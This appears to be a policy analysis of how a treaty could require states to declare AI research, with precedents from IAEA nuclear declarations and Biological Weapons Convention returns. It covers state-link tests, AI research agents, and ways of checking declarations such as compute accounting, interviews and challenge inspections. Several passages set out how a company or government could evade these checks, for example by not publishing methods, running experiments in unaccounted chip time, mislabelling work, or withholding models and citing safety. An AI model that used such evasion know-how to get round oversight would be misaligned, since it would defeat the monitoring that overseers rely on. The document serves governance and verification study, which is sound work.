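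Adding a floor for hardware would help with the techniques that need many chips and few operations. MIRI's draft requires governments to register any cluster with more than the power of 16 H100s. If a project were declarable when it used at least that much hardware or at least 10²² operations, the count would rise from 12 to at least 19. (Barnett has no hardware figures for three of the others.)

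Much of the small work eventually leads to large experiments. Scher notes that many ideas that do well in small experiments fail at scale, so a developer has to test them again with far more compute before relying on them. A floor would cover these larger tests. The government would learn about an idea when a company took it seriously, later than the IAEA hears about a feasibility study but well before the company releases a model.

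### When AI agents run the experiments

An IAEA declaration lists projects, on the assumption that someone decides to start each one and that each lasts long enough to describe. Both assumptions may not hold for research done by AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, so the exact share is uncertain, but an increase that large is hard to dismiss. According to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July saying that the companies were close to fully automating AI research.

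Suppose a researcher tells an agent to make a training program use less compute. Over a weekend the agent tries 400 changes. Most are adjustments to settings, thirty are small changes to the optimizer, and one is a new optimizer that saves 15% of the compute. The company could describe this as one project, as 400 experiments, or as routine maintenance. The researcher may not have intended to invent an optimizer, so a test based on motive could miss it. By Monday the work is finished, and it is too late to declare it in advance.

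The same thing could happen in a project that nobody would think of declaring. An agent working on the tumour detector might write a new training method because the old one was slow. Under MIRI's draft, researchers would report inadvertent discoveries through a secure channel, but that depends on somebody noticing what the agent has found.

It would probably be better to declare standing programmes, such as "reduce the compute needed for pretraining", than individual experiments, which would make the declarations long and useless. Each entry would give the compute allotted to the programme and the number of people and agents working on it. The company would update the entry when the goal changed or the compute passed some multiple of the declared figure. The entry would give less detail about each idea than an IAEA entry does, but a company could keep it accurate.

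Agents make some of this easier because their instructions and experiments are usually written down, which gives a reviewer more evidence of purpose than an engineer's memory would. Scher adds that close monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than close monitoring of people. But people who can copy a capable research agent no longer need to recruit scarce specialists. A secret project then needs only chips, and it no longer has experts who might resign, publish or talk.

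### Objections, and how the drafters answer them

Restricting research goes against a basic principle of academic life, and Scher and colleagues accept that it is "normally a bad idea". They argue that it is necessary here because AI improves through both compute and algorithms, so a limit on one would leave the other free to improve. They worry that steady progress in algorithms would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous, and that progress could also come in sudden jumps. They credit the transformer alone with a 7.2-fold saving in compute, or about two years of progress, and fear that an entirely different approach to AI might need much less compute.

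That's a coherent case if one shares their view of the danger, but the text's restrictions are broad. It forbids parties to assist banned research by funding, publishing or teaching it. The drafters cite as precedent the American rule that information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, and they acknowledge that the courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional.

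Another objection is that the same methods serve medicine, science and industry. The drafters reply that their text exempts specific applications and says parties should encourage them. This exemption protects a tumour detector well enough, but it does little for people who write general tools used by both hospitals and frontier companies. Scher admits that the later effects of research are inherently difficult to predict, and that clumsy restrictions could damage research they were not meant to cover.

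Small groups have a separate complaint, since a doctoral student doesn't have a large company's lawyers to work out what the rules mean. The drafters answer that runs below 10²² operations need no approval, and that few individuals own more than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. But those limits are in the articles on training and chips. Article VIII, which would worry the student most, has no minimum size, so someone with a single chip and a good idea about optimizers could be doing banned research. The transformer's history shows why the drafters set no minimum.

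Scher suggests that researchers could register their plans before starting and get an automated answer, which would be much faster than the ethics boards that review medical studies. But a student might not trust the answer, particularly if the boundaries could change within the month.

### A ban needs a sharper border than a declaration

Most of these objections are to a ban. If a ban is vague, people doing permitted work stop to be safe, while people who want to break the rules argue that their work is permitted. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut the total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. A ban is meant to reduce this research, but some of the lost work would be permitted work close to what is banned.

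Under a duty to declare, an unnecessary entry takes someone an hour or two, and the work goes on. Officials can therefore use the IAEA's broad wording and ask for anything related "in part" to general-purpose AI. A drafter of a ban would want the narrower word "specifically". The optimizer could reasonably be declarable under a treaty that requires declarations and permitted under one that bans research.

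Declaring a project before it starts also shifts the hard decision of how to classify it from the researcher to officials who see many such declarations. Scher makes this point about registering plans in advance. If prohibited work goes ahead under such a system, either the officials misclassified it or somebody evaded registration, and evasion is hard to pass off as a misunderstanding.

MIRI's "Controlled" category is already close to this. Researchers could continue Controlled research, but governments would monitor it and make it available to the Research Controls division. In the first stage of the drafters' suggested path to the full agreement, the United States and China would track AI hardware and research and make limited declarations about them. The bans would come only in the fourth stage.

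A vague definition still weakens a duty to declare, because omitting a project can count as a violation only if the project clearly had to be declared. South Korea's experts disagreed even about reactor fuel, so they would surely disagree about a general-purpose optimizer. A company that left one out of its declaration could say it had read the definition differently, and it might be telling the truth.

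One remedy is to require companies to declare a narrow list of work, and to ask them to declare work in a wider area when in doubt. The mandatory list could cover any programme whose stated goal is to train general-purpose models with less compute, time or data, if its experiments pass 10²² operations or use more than 16 H100s at once. Two officials applying this definition would reach the same answer most of the time, and it would have caught about half of Barnett's list. It would miss an advance as important as the transformer if three people made it on one machine, and no wording that spares ordinary academic research would reliably catch such a case.

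## How much AI research would a state-link test catch?

A good definition of AI research would achieve little if the duty to declare covered only state-linked work. The nuclear clause counts work as state-linked if a state funds, specifically authorizes or controls it, or if somebody carries it out on the state's behalf. This test leaves out most private work, which matters less for nuclear research than for AI research because nuclear research depends heavily on public money. Companies do most frontier AI research, and in the United States they pay for nearly all of it.

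In 2024 private investors put about $109 billion into American AI companies, according to Stanford University's AI Index, compared with $9 billion in China and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom. US civilian agencies budgeted roughly $3 billion a year for AI research around that time. The two American figures aren't directly comparable, because investors' money also pays for sales staff and offices, and the agencies' budgets leave out military research. But the investment figure also leaves out what Google and Meta spend from their own profits, so the public share of frontier research is probably a few per cent at most.

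The Chinese figure is harder to interpret because the state is a large investor there. The economists Beraja, Peng and colleagues estimated that Chinese government venture funds invested roughly $200 billion in AI firms between 2000 and 2023, though the estimate covers a very broad range of firms.

### The four links

| | United States | China | United Kingdom and EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded | Research grants; free time on public computers | Government-backed institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory; city investment funds | Research grants; free time on public computers |
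| Specifically authorized | No federal licence for training a model | Checks before a public launch, but not before research | Notice to the European Commission, but no licence |
| Controlled | National laboratories | State-owned companies such as China Telecom, which trains its own language models | The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body |
| On behalf of | Defence contracts | Contracts with ministries and the army | Government contracts |

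Free computing time should count as funding, since computing is often the largest cost of AI research. Researchers trained BLOOM, a large open language model released in 2022, on a French public supercomputer with a grant of computing time. France would then have to declare a project like that even if it paid none of the researchers' salaries.

Defence contracts are the main link between the US government and the leading companies. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The government would have to declare research under those contracts, but not the companies' other research, because the test applies to each project and not to the whole company.

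Where the work is done can matter as much as who funds it. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips for its Argonne laboratory, which industry would help fund and use. A company's training run at Argonne would be declarable, like the private laser project in Ruritania's government laboratory, but an identical run in the company's own data centre would not.

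The nuclear clause leaves open whether tax relief counts as state funding, because it qualifies "authorized" with "specifically" but does not qualify "funded". American and British companies can claim tax relief on their research spending. If that relief counts, nearly every AI company in both countries is state-funded. Few governments would accept this reading, but an AI treaty should explicitly rule it out.

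At the other extreme, a government that wanted a short declaration could count only research that it controls. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* describes the link as "government-controlled". The phrase is shorthand for members of Congress, not a legal position, but taken literally it would exclude most university grants and perhaps the defence contracts too.

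### Does registration count as authorization?

The IAEA gives licensing as an example of state involvement, but frontier AI laws mostly require less than a licence. The EU requires large developers to notify it and New York will require them to register, but neither makes them wait for permission to train. A sensible test of authorization is whether the authority could have refused, so registration doesn't count.

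China is a closer case. Under rules from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before it offers a chatbot to the public, and regulators can delay a launch. But the rules exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so the state authorizes the service, while the research behind it needs no approval.

The British nuclear regulator counts a site licence as authorization, so it would probably interpret the word more broadly. If AI registration were treated the same way, everything a registered developer does would count as linked to the state.

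If a government had to approve every large training run, every such run would be state-linked, while a country with no AI law would have far less to declare. Declarations would therefore be most complete where regulation was already strict, and governments would have a reason to regulate lightly or to rely on informal requests instead of formal approval.

### When does a request become control?

The United States recently made a request of this kind. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The bodies they told included the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, and VandeHei could not establish whether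 all of them did.

A Reuters story, which The Jerusalem Post ran as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, went further. Its two unnamed sources said all three companies had paused. Google's cryptography research had slowed almost to a stop in November, and one source said Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings, they said, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. They announced no pause, and endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop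 adversaries from making similar discoveries. OpenAI's Sam Altman sounded more deferential on a podcast the next day, saying the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

One question in a state-link test is whether the state controlled the research. International courts have defined control when deciding whether a government is responsible for what an armed group does. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not hold the United States responsible for their abuses because nobody had shown that it had effective control of the operations. Under a test that strict, a request to pause probably wouldn't count as control. However, the IAEA's phrase "administrative control" seems looser, and the courts were deciding who was to blame rather than what a state should report.

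A company may also find it hard to refuse a favour to an agency that can delay its next product. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Still, a company that could have refused but agreed has kept control of its research, at least formally.

The NSA's next steps could settle the matter. Reuters reported that the agency was considering security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, and a first look at any significant findings. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. If the government picks who may do the research and sees the results first, it controls the work in the ordinary sense of the word, even if it has issued no order. Clearances might also count as specific authorization.

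An AI treaty could define a state as controlling a project if it could in practice decide whether the work went ahead, who did it or who saw the results. An informal arrangement would then count as much as a law.

The link would still cover only the cryptography research, not the rest of the companies' work. The declaration might also look odd. A stopped project gets one final entry, so a private project that became state-linked only when the government halted it could be declared for the first time in its final entry.

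Secrecy is the larger difficulty. VandeHei reports that the discussions began in the summer and stayed secret for months. Other countries had no way to know that a link existed, and a government that hides its involvement in a project is unlikely to declare the project.

### The same words, different burdens

Suppose an American company and a Chinese company each spend $10 billion a year on AI research. The American company has a defence research contract worth $200 million a year, so the US would have to declare the work under that contract, which is 2% of the company's research. The Chinese company has no such contract, but it sold new shares to a city investment fund, and the money covers 5% of its research budget. The fund invested in the company as a whole, so its money pays for a small part of every project. International law treats a city government as part of the state, and partial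 funding is enough in the IAEA's samples, so China would have to declare all of the company's research.

This is close to how some Chinese companies raise money. Zhipu, a leading developer of language models, took investment from funds owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu in early 2025. The same could happen to American companies, since the US government bought about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel that August.

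China would probably argue that a shareholder isn't a research sponsor. Its declaration might then include China Telecom and the Shanghai AI Laboratory but leave out Zhipu. It might also leave out DeepSeek, whose early models came from a private hedge fund's offshoot. The United States could reply that the Chinese state controls them all, because a 2017 law obliges organisations to support state intelligence work. China could respond by pointing to the NSA's requests.

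Each side could plausibly argue that its own declaration should be short and its rival's long. The nuclear treaty is workable despite this sort of ambiguity because inspectors mostly check material. In an AI treaty built around research declarations, the ambiguity would affect the main source of information.

### What the biological weapons forms ask

The Biological Weapons Convention already has states report research every year, with mixed results. The convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but allows defensive work, such as developing a vaccine against anthrax. Defensive and offensive work can look alike in a laboratory. The parties agreed to this annual exchange of information in 1986 to reduce suspicion, and they extended it in 1991.

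The forms cover research centres and laboratories, national biological defence programmes, disease outbreaks, publication of results, relevant laws, past offensive or defensive programmes, and vaccine factories, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). For defence research, a state reports each programme's objectives, its funding, and the share that goes to outside contractors. Returns are due by 15 April and cover the previous calendar year. In *How to submit*, the unit tells states that a late return is much better than none.

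Many states send no return. The number of returns rose from 106 in 2023 to a record 113 in 2024, according to *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (CBW Events, 2025) by Richard Guthrie, who reports on the convention's meetings. The convention had 189 parties in 2025, so only about three in five sent a return, almost forty years after the system began.

Critics also doubt the returns that states do submit. Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 experts for *BWC confidence-building measures*. The problems they listed were low participation, concerns about completeness and accuracy, a lack of analysis, and restricted access to many of the returns. The convention has no organisation like the IAEA to check the returns, only a support unit for which the parties approved four staff. Guthrie reports broad agreement that the forms aren't detailed enough to show whether a state is complying,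 and adds that doubts about what the system achieves may put some governments off taking part. Asking for less information would probably bring in more returns, but each one would be less useful.

The forms are also hard to change. The parties last revised them in 2011, and only slightly, according to a United Nations transcript of a 2025 briefing. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that Russia was still pressing its proposal to cover military laboratories that states run abroad at talks in August 2026. The working group decides by consensus, so one objection can block a change.

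Guthrie does see a benefit that doesn't depend on what other countries do with the forms. To fill them in, ministries that rarely talk to one another have to share information, and a government may discover work it didn't know it was responsible for. Probably few governments today could list all the AI research their own departments fund.

A state-link test would catch a military AI programme, including the contractors' share, but miss a company that trains a stronger model with its own money. The defence form has the same weakness. The vaccine form, by contrast, covers private as well as government factories, because it applies to any factory that makes a licensed vaccine.

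### Widening the link, or dropping it

One remedy is to keep the four links but define authorization to include registration, notification and any government review of a model before release. This would cover most large developers in the EU, New York and China without imposing a new duty on anyone, since governments already have their names. But it stretches "specifically authorized" well beyond its ordinary meaning. It would also miss developers in countries that have no such requirements, and a government could shorten its declaration by repealing its own AI law.

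The other remedy is to ignore the state link and have each state require reports from every company that does the listed research. Rival states would then have to report the same information about the same kinds of work, whoever paid for it. The vaccine form ignores the link, and Canada's nuclear regulations nearly do.

That equality would be harder to achieve than a broad definition of authorization. Every party would need a law with penalties, and some parliaments would refuse to pass one. Companies might also sue. In 2024 a US appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content, because the duty probably violated their freedom of speech. A requirement to submit a technical report about a training programme is easier to defend, and American companies already have to report private enrichment research. Even so, a court challenge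 could delay the treaty for years.

Governments would also take on responsibility for what companies hide. Germany and Japan reasonably objected to this in the nuclear talks, because private nuclear research could be going on in any university or factory. Frontier AI research needs large clusters of chips, so a government would have far fewer organisations to ask. The treaty could keep the weaker duty to make "every reasonable effort" but set a minimum, such as passing a reporting law and asking everyone who operates a cluster above a stated size each year.

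A direct duty would also have to cover companies' work abroad, unlike the nuclear clause on private research. Otherwise an American company that trained its models in a data centre in the Gulf would not have to report the work to the United States. The host country could report the training run if it had joined the treaty, but it might know only how many chips the company had rented. The treaty could require both countries to declare the work, so that analysts could compare the two entries.

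## How could an AI research declaration be checked?

If a government declared its companies' AI research, an outside body would have to check the entries against other information, much as the IAEA does for nuclear research. It could use many sources, including papers, patents, job adverts, released models and records of computing. But most of this information describes work that nobody is hiding, and the companies closest to the frontier reveal the least.

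### What the leading companies still publish

Published papers are the simplest evidence to use. If a company's researchers describe a new optimizer that they tested on a large language model, and their government has declared no such work, the checking body can ask why. Missing papers are harder to interpret. Flyorov could learn something from the absence of papers in 1942 because the American and British physicists he followed had normally published.

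Private AI companies often publish little or no research. John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his colleagues searched for papers from all 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies worth more than $1 billion) that existed between 1998 and 2025, counting only papers with a company researcher as first or corresponding author. More than half of the companies had none, according to 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, a Chinese news report on the study. Together the companies produced about 0.1% of the AI papers published in 2025. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had five or more papers that counted.

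These figures make the industry look more secretive than it is. Google, Microsoft and Meta are public companies, so the study leaves them out. Ioannidis and his colleagues also didn't track the blog posts and technical reports in which many AI companies now announce their results. But a company decides what goes into a blog post, and no reviewer asks for the missing details.

Large technology companies publish much more, though perhaps less than they used to. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that they funded 10% of the papers at top AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, and that industry-funded papers declined after 2020. The companies may have been doing as much research as before but publishing it in cheaper, faster outlets.

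Most papers on foundation models now come from academic institutions, but most of the strongest models come from companies. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) attributes 4,851 papers on foundation models to 611 academic institutions and 1,425, about 22% of the total, to 163 companies. Yet companies produced more than 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, part of the AI Index. For several of their most resource-intensive systems, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, the number of parameters, the amount of data or the length of training, which are details a checking body would want.

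To hide a new training method, then, a company could simply not write it up. Nobody would find that odd.

### Searching the papers that do exist

Publications are a better check on university research, as long as somebody can find the relevant papers. Many AI papers first appear on arXiv, a free server for papers that journals haven't yet reviewed. It received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, roughly twice as many as two years earlier, according to its announcement *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). On 1 October it began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. Submissions still rose to 42,152 that month, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

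Those totals include papers in physics, mathematics and other fields. If a checking body searched all these papers with software that wrongly flagged 1% of them, its staff would have to rule out about 400 papers a month. If real omissions were rare, most flags would be false, as with the Korean lists of nuclear projects.

The cap wouldn't help much. It applies to each submitter, not each laboratory, so a company with 500 researchers could still post 1,000 papers a month. The cap may also push some papers onto other servers and company websites, which the search would then have to cover.

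Reading so many papers is no longer the main obstacle. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences for seven things, such as shared code and a description of the hardware, and verified 160 of the results by hand. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. For most academic papers, a checking body could therefore run the code itself and measure how much compute the method saves.

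Software that is good at checking whether a paper links to its code may be poor at deciding whether an optimizer relates closely enough to general-purpose AI to need declaring, because that decision requires judgment.

### Patents, co-authors and hiring

A patent has to explain how an invention works, so it can be better evidence than a blog post, but AI companies have little reason to file one. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas, quoted by 许, contrasts them with drug companies, which can publish a finding and still protect it with a patent. Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017 and Google patented parts of it, but Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta points out in the same article that nobody pays Google to use it.

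Checks based on patents would also be uneven. China leads in AI patent grants, according to Stanford HAI, so a checking body would have many Chinese filings to ask about, but none from companies, in China or elsewhere, that kept their research secret instead of patenting it.

Co-authored papers can reveal work that a company doesn't announce, because university partners often want to publish. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that such papers have grown in number and share since about 2017. Its ten companies with the most papers include Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and Meta, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Rankings like this depend on which papers a study covers and how it counts them. Google has only 57 papers on this list, against 544 for Alibaba, while the count of foundation-model papers puts Google and Microsoft ahead of every other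 institution. A company could hide a partnership by hiring the professor as a consultant and forbidding publication.

Companies' recruiting is harder to hide. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* has a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, and a database that includes staff numbers. If a company suddenly advertised for people who could train models across scattered sites, a checking body would look for a matching programme in the declaration. The company could avoid this by writing vaguer adverts, recruiting privately or reassigning existing staff.

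Famous researchers attract attention when they change employers. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, left Google for OpenAI, and The Information published the news the same day OpenAI told its staff. Outsiders learned almost at once where Shazeer would work, but not what he would work on.

### Released models and known data centres

A company can keep its training recipe secret, but once it releases a model, anybody can test how well it performs. Outsiders can also estimate the training compute of many models independently, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If a company's new model matches last year's with about a tenth of the compute, somebody must have found a better method or better data, and the declaration should include a programme that could have produced the improvement. If people can download the model's parameters, analysts can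 also work out much of its design, though probably not which optimizer trained it.

This evidence appears after the research is over, and it may stop appearing. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises an Axios story reporting that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most capable models. One option under debate is to keep future models for internal use. A company that wanted to hide something could do the same and give safety as its reason.

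Computing records are a better check on how much research a company does than on what the research is about. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done. Inspectors check the register by rerunning some of the listed jobs at another data centre that both sides trust. The operator can then show that its chips didn't have enough time left over for a forbidden training run.

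That argument works for large runs but not for small experiments. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100 chips and accounts for 95% of their time. The other 5% is equivalent to 5,000 chips running full time. At a useful rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, those chips could perform 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. That is too few for a single run at California's threshold, but enough to repeat the experiments behind the transformer about 1.6 million times.

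The company could also enter an experiment under the wrong heading. Work on making a finished model cheaper to run may use much the same code as work on making the next one cheaper to train, and an inspector might have to read that code to tell them apart.

### Article IX: checking through people

MIRI's draft agreement relies heavily on people to check its research restrictions. Under Article IX, each government would have an agency know the researchers who work close to restricted subjects, tell them where the limits are and punish violations. The agreement's Research Controls division could also interview current and former specialists, track whether they are still employed, and place auditors in high-risk organisations, including former AI companies. Another version, on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, also includes monitoring researchers' whereabouts.

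Interviews can reveal why a team ran an experiment. The 2025 draft provides for them, but the IAEA's protocol doesn't. Under the draft, the United States and China would conduct the interviews, and a researcher's home government could oversee them to prevent misconduct. Few people would admit to working on a secret government project while an official from that government listened.

Whistleblowers could speak more freely, because the draft would give them anonymous channels, offer asylum to them and their families, and cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevented them from reporting. Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective and useful for checking many kinds of claim. Both methods would probably work well for research projects, because even a junior member of the team would know the project's purpose. A government could reduce the risk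 of exposure by keeping the team small and choosing people with strong reasons to stay loyal.

Someone would also have to act on a tip. The draft allows "challenge inspections" of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 inspections a year in any one country. Each inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself.

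The draft's most practical check applies to medium-sized training runs, which it allows only if they use approved methods. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in one, Scher and colleagues would treat it as evidence that somebody had done restricted research.

Inspectors could check a declaration by looking for the results of research in large training runs, an approach that resembles the IAEA's swipe samples. If they noticed a new optimizer in a large run, they could ask which declared programme it came from, without having to find the small experiment that produced it. The company could reply that it had found the idea in somebody else's paper, and with more than 40,000 new papers a month, it might well find one that supports this explanation.

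### How many people would inspectors have to watch?

The drafters think checks on people are feasible because few people could do the work. Scher and colleagues give rough estimates for progressively wider groups.

| Group | Estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Common belief in the field; the head of an Amazon AI lab put the number to be trusted with a huge compute budget below 150 |
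| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | 2,708 contributors credited on six models, with an allowance for other companies |
| People who attend top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Attendance estimates |
| Employees of relevant hardware companies | About 1 million | Company headcounts |
| People with at least basic technical AI knowledge | Millions or tens of millions | Users of an AI-sharing site and students on a popular course |

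If inspectors interviewed each of the 5,000 once a year, they would hold about 20 interviews every working day, which a modest organisation could manage. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the draft came out, Scher (2025) put the technical staff of top companies lower, at 1,000 or 2,000. The estimate of 5,000 is partly a guess because Anthropic and xAI don't publish enough about who works on their models, and it will get harder to update if other companies stop crediting contributors.

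All these numbers assume that people do the research. In the talk, Scher added the condition "as long as it's mainly humans that you're worried about", which holds less well now. The AI Security Institute (2026), the British government's AI testing body, described the change in a letter to the prime minister on 29 November. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to the letter, OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares.

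A staff list now describes only part of OpenAI's research workforce, although spending on agents doesn't measure their results and they probably waste a good deal of it. If copies of a research agent can replace scarce specialists, a government could staff a secret project with thirty physicists who had never worked on AI, and none of them would appear on an inspector's list.

Inspectors would then have to find out what people were asking AI models to do, which Scher calls a much harder problem. On a register of chip use, an agent designing an optimizer looks much like one writing a customer's software. According to the draft's notes on chip monitoring, checking what an existing model does is much harder than checking whether somebody is training a new one. In August 2025 the drafters could play this down, because the models of the time didn't obviously seem able to speed up AI research much.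 A year later, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research and development.

### Why most verification work leaves research out

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements don't address how to check research. Scher and Thiergart, for example, look at how to find AI chips, confirm that known chips aren't doing a large training run, and confirm that a developer has submitted the right model for testing. They think many agreements could be verified, given enough political will, but list better algorithms among the main difficulties. They treat research as something that weakens the checks on training, and don't set out to detect it.

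*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) has a similar scope, covering rules on large-scale development and deployment. It found that even for these rules, the specific technical problems had mostly received little or no work by early 2025. One reason is that inspectors would face an unusual opponent, a government that could get chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users to work together to deceive them. The exceptions it mentions are small. In 2024 funders granted $4.1 million for research on chips that can prove what they are doing, and in 2025 they announced a further $2 million to $10 million for such hardware. These chips might help inspectors count operations but wouldn't help them recognise a new idea.

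Scher, who has tried to design checks on research itself, called the verification of a research ban one of the weak points of the plan, described the list of methods as a "kitchen sink approach", and wasn't sure that it would work. One worry was that the United States and China would each hold back some chips and a few top scientists for a secret project, in case the other did. The published draft is a little more hopeful about detecting large projects. Scher and colleagues think that a determined intelligence service would probably notice a large secret effort, but that one with a few researchers and ordinary hardware could escape notice.

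These doubts come from people who want the restrictions to succeed, so they would be hard to dismiss as excuses. But they concern catching a government determined to cheat. Checking papers, staff moves and unexplained methods in large runs would work better against a company that had merely forgotten to report something, as the IAEA's searches did in South Korea.

### How far does the Manchester Compact reach?

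Governments have started to discuss what AI companies should disclose, but not yet whether they should list their research. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for an international "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the four "guardrails" it would have: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks; and AI should be a force for good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

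Burnham's main concern is research in which AI systems improve themselves with little or no human involvement, but the promised disclosure is about risks and incidents. A company that found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute would have no incident to report, and would have to disclose the method only if it decided that the method was itself a risk. Burnham asked the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind what they were seeing in their own research. Those two conversations were a kind of declaration, but they gave other governments nothing to check.

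The independent checks also seem not to cover research. Britain is offering the AI Security Institute's help with evaluating models, and an evaluator can test a model without learning how its developer made it. Anthropic and OpenAI have already sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they worry about trade secrets, according to a Reuters investigation described by Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. An inspector of research programmes would see far more trade secrets than an evaluator does.

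The AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The standards could call for every large developer to report how much of its research AI agents do and how much compute the agents use. Anthropic has already published an estimate of its agents' share of research, and OpenAI has put a price on its agents' work. Regular reports of the agents' share and compute use would cover some of the research that worries Burnham, and nobody would have to agree on a definition of algorithmic efficiency first.

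## Can research be declared without giving away the know-how?

Companies and governments won't accept a duty to declare research if it hands their work to rivals. The IAEA mostly avoids this problem by asking only for a general description of each project. It tells states that "Details are not required or needed" as long as it can see what the researchers are doing, over what period and why. The description has seven parts: the title, the project number, the state's connection to the project, the work itself, the objectives and progress, the intended application and any foreign partner. If several organisations share the work, the state explains who does what. The state also names the stage of the fuel cycle and gives an address precise enough for inspectors to find the site.

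### What a rival learns from one entry

Ruritania's laser project, RAPA Isotope Separation, is a good test because a cheap way to enrich uranium with lasers would interest many people. The first phase tests whether the university's molecular method would work for uranium, and its entry lists the location as building RA-18 of the government laboratory. The researchers have just begun and expect to finish by the end of 2003.

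A foreign laser physicist would learn from the entry that somebody is paying to try the molecular method on uranium, and that lasers already on the market might be good enough. The physicist wouldn't learn which lasers, what wavelengths, how cold the gas has to be or how much separation the university achieved, and finding those things out is most of the work. The entry would be more useful to a spy, because it identifies a building and a university whose staff know the method.

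The yearly updates can give away more than the first entry does. In Ruritania's next declaration, the second phase ends a year later than planned so that the team can assess every commercially available laser that might suit uranium. A rival could reasonably guess that the work on the first two lasers was inconclusive.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives a similar pair of sample declarations in its *Guidelines for the preparation and submission of declarations* (2025). In the first, an imaginary company reports that it will assess whether a new enrichment laser is feasible. In the second, a year later, it reports that it has finished the assessment and is buying equipment for the practical phase. The company never discloses the result, but buying the equipment suggests that the assessment was favorable.

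Declaring nuclear research gives away less than it might seem, because knowing that something works doesn't make a rival able to do it. One of ONR's sample descriptions concerns a strong, chemically inert fibre for high-speed centrifuge rotors. A rival who reads it still has to make the fibre, wind it into a tube and spin the tube without bursting it.

### What inspectors see, and whom they may tell

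If inspectors visit a laboratory, the state can ask for managed access under Article 7 of the Additional Protocol to stop the spread of information that would help others make weapons, to meet safety and security rules, or to protect commercial secrets. For example, a workshop might cover its machines but let inspectors take swipe samples from the floor. The term came into arms control with the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to *Managed Access* by Kohen, Rivers and Gilbert.

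Under the model text, the arrangement must still let inspectors obtain "credible assurance of the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities" at the location. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom* (2024) requires only that inspectors in Britain be able to resolve a question or inconsistency about the declaration. This weaker requirement makes sense for a country with nuclear weapons, where the IAEA isn't trying to show that all nuclear work is peaceful.

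ONR wants operators to mention the need for managed access in the declaration, and its sample entries for both laser projects do so. The two sides should agree on the restrictions before the visit starts. They then hold an opening meeting to settle practical points, such as whether inspectors may use a camera.

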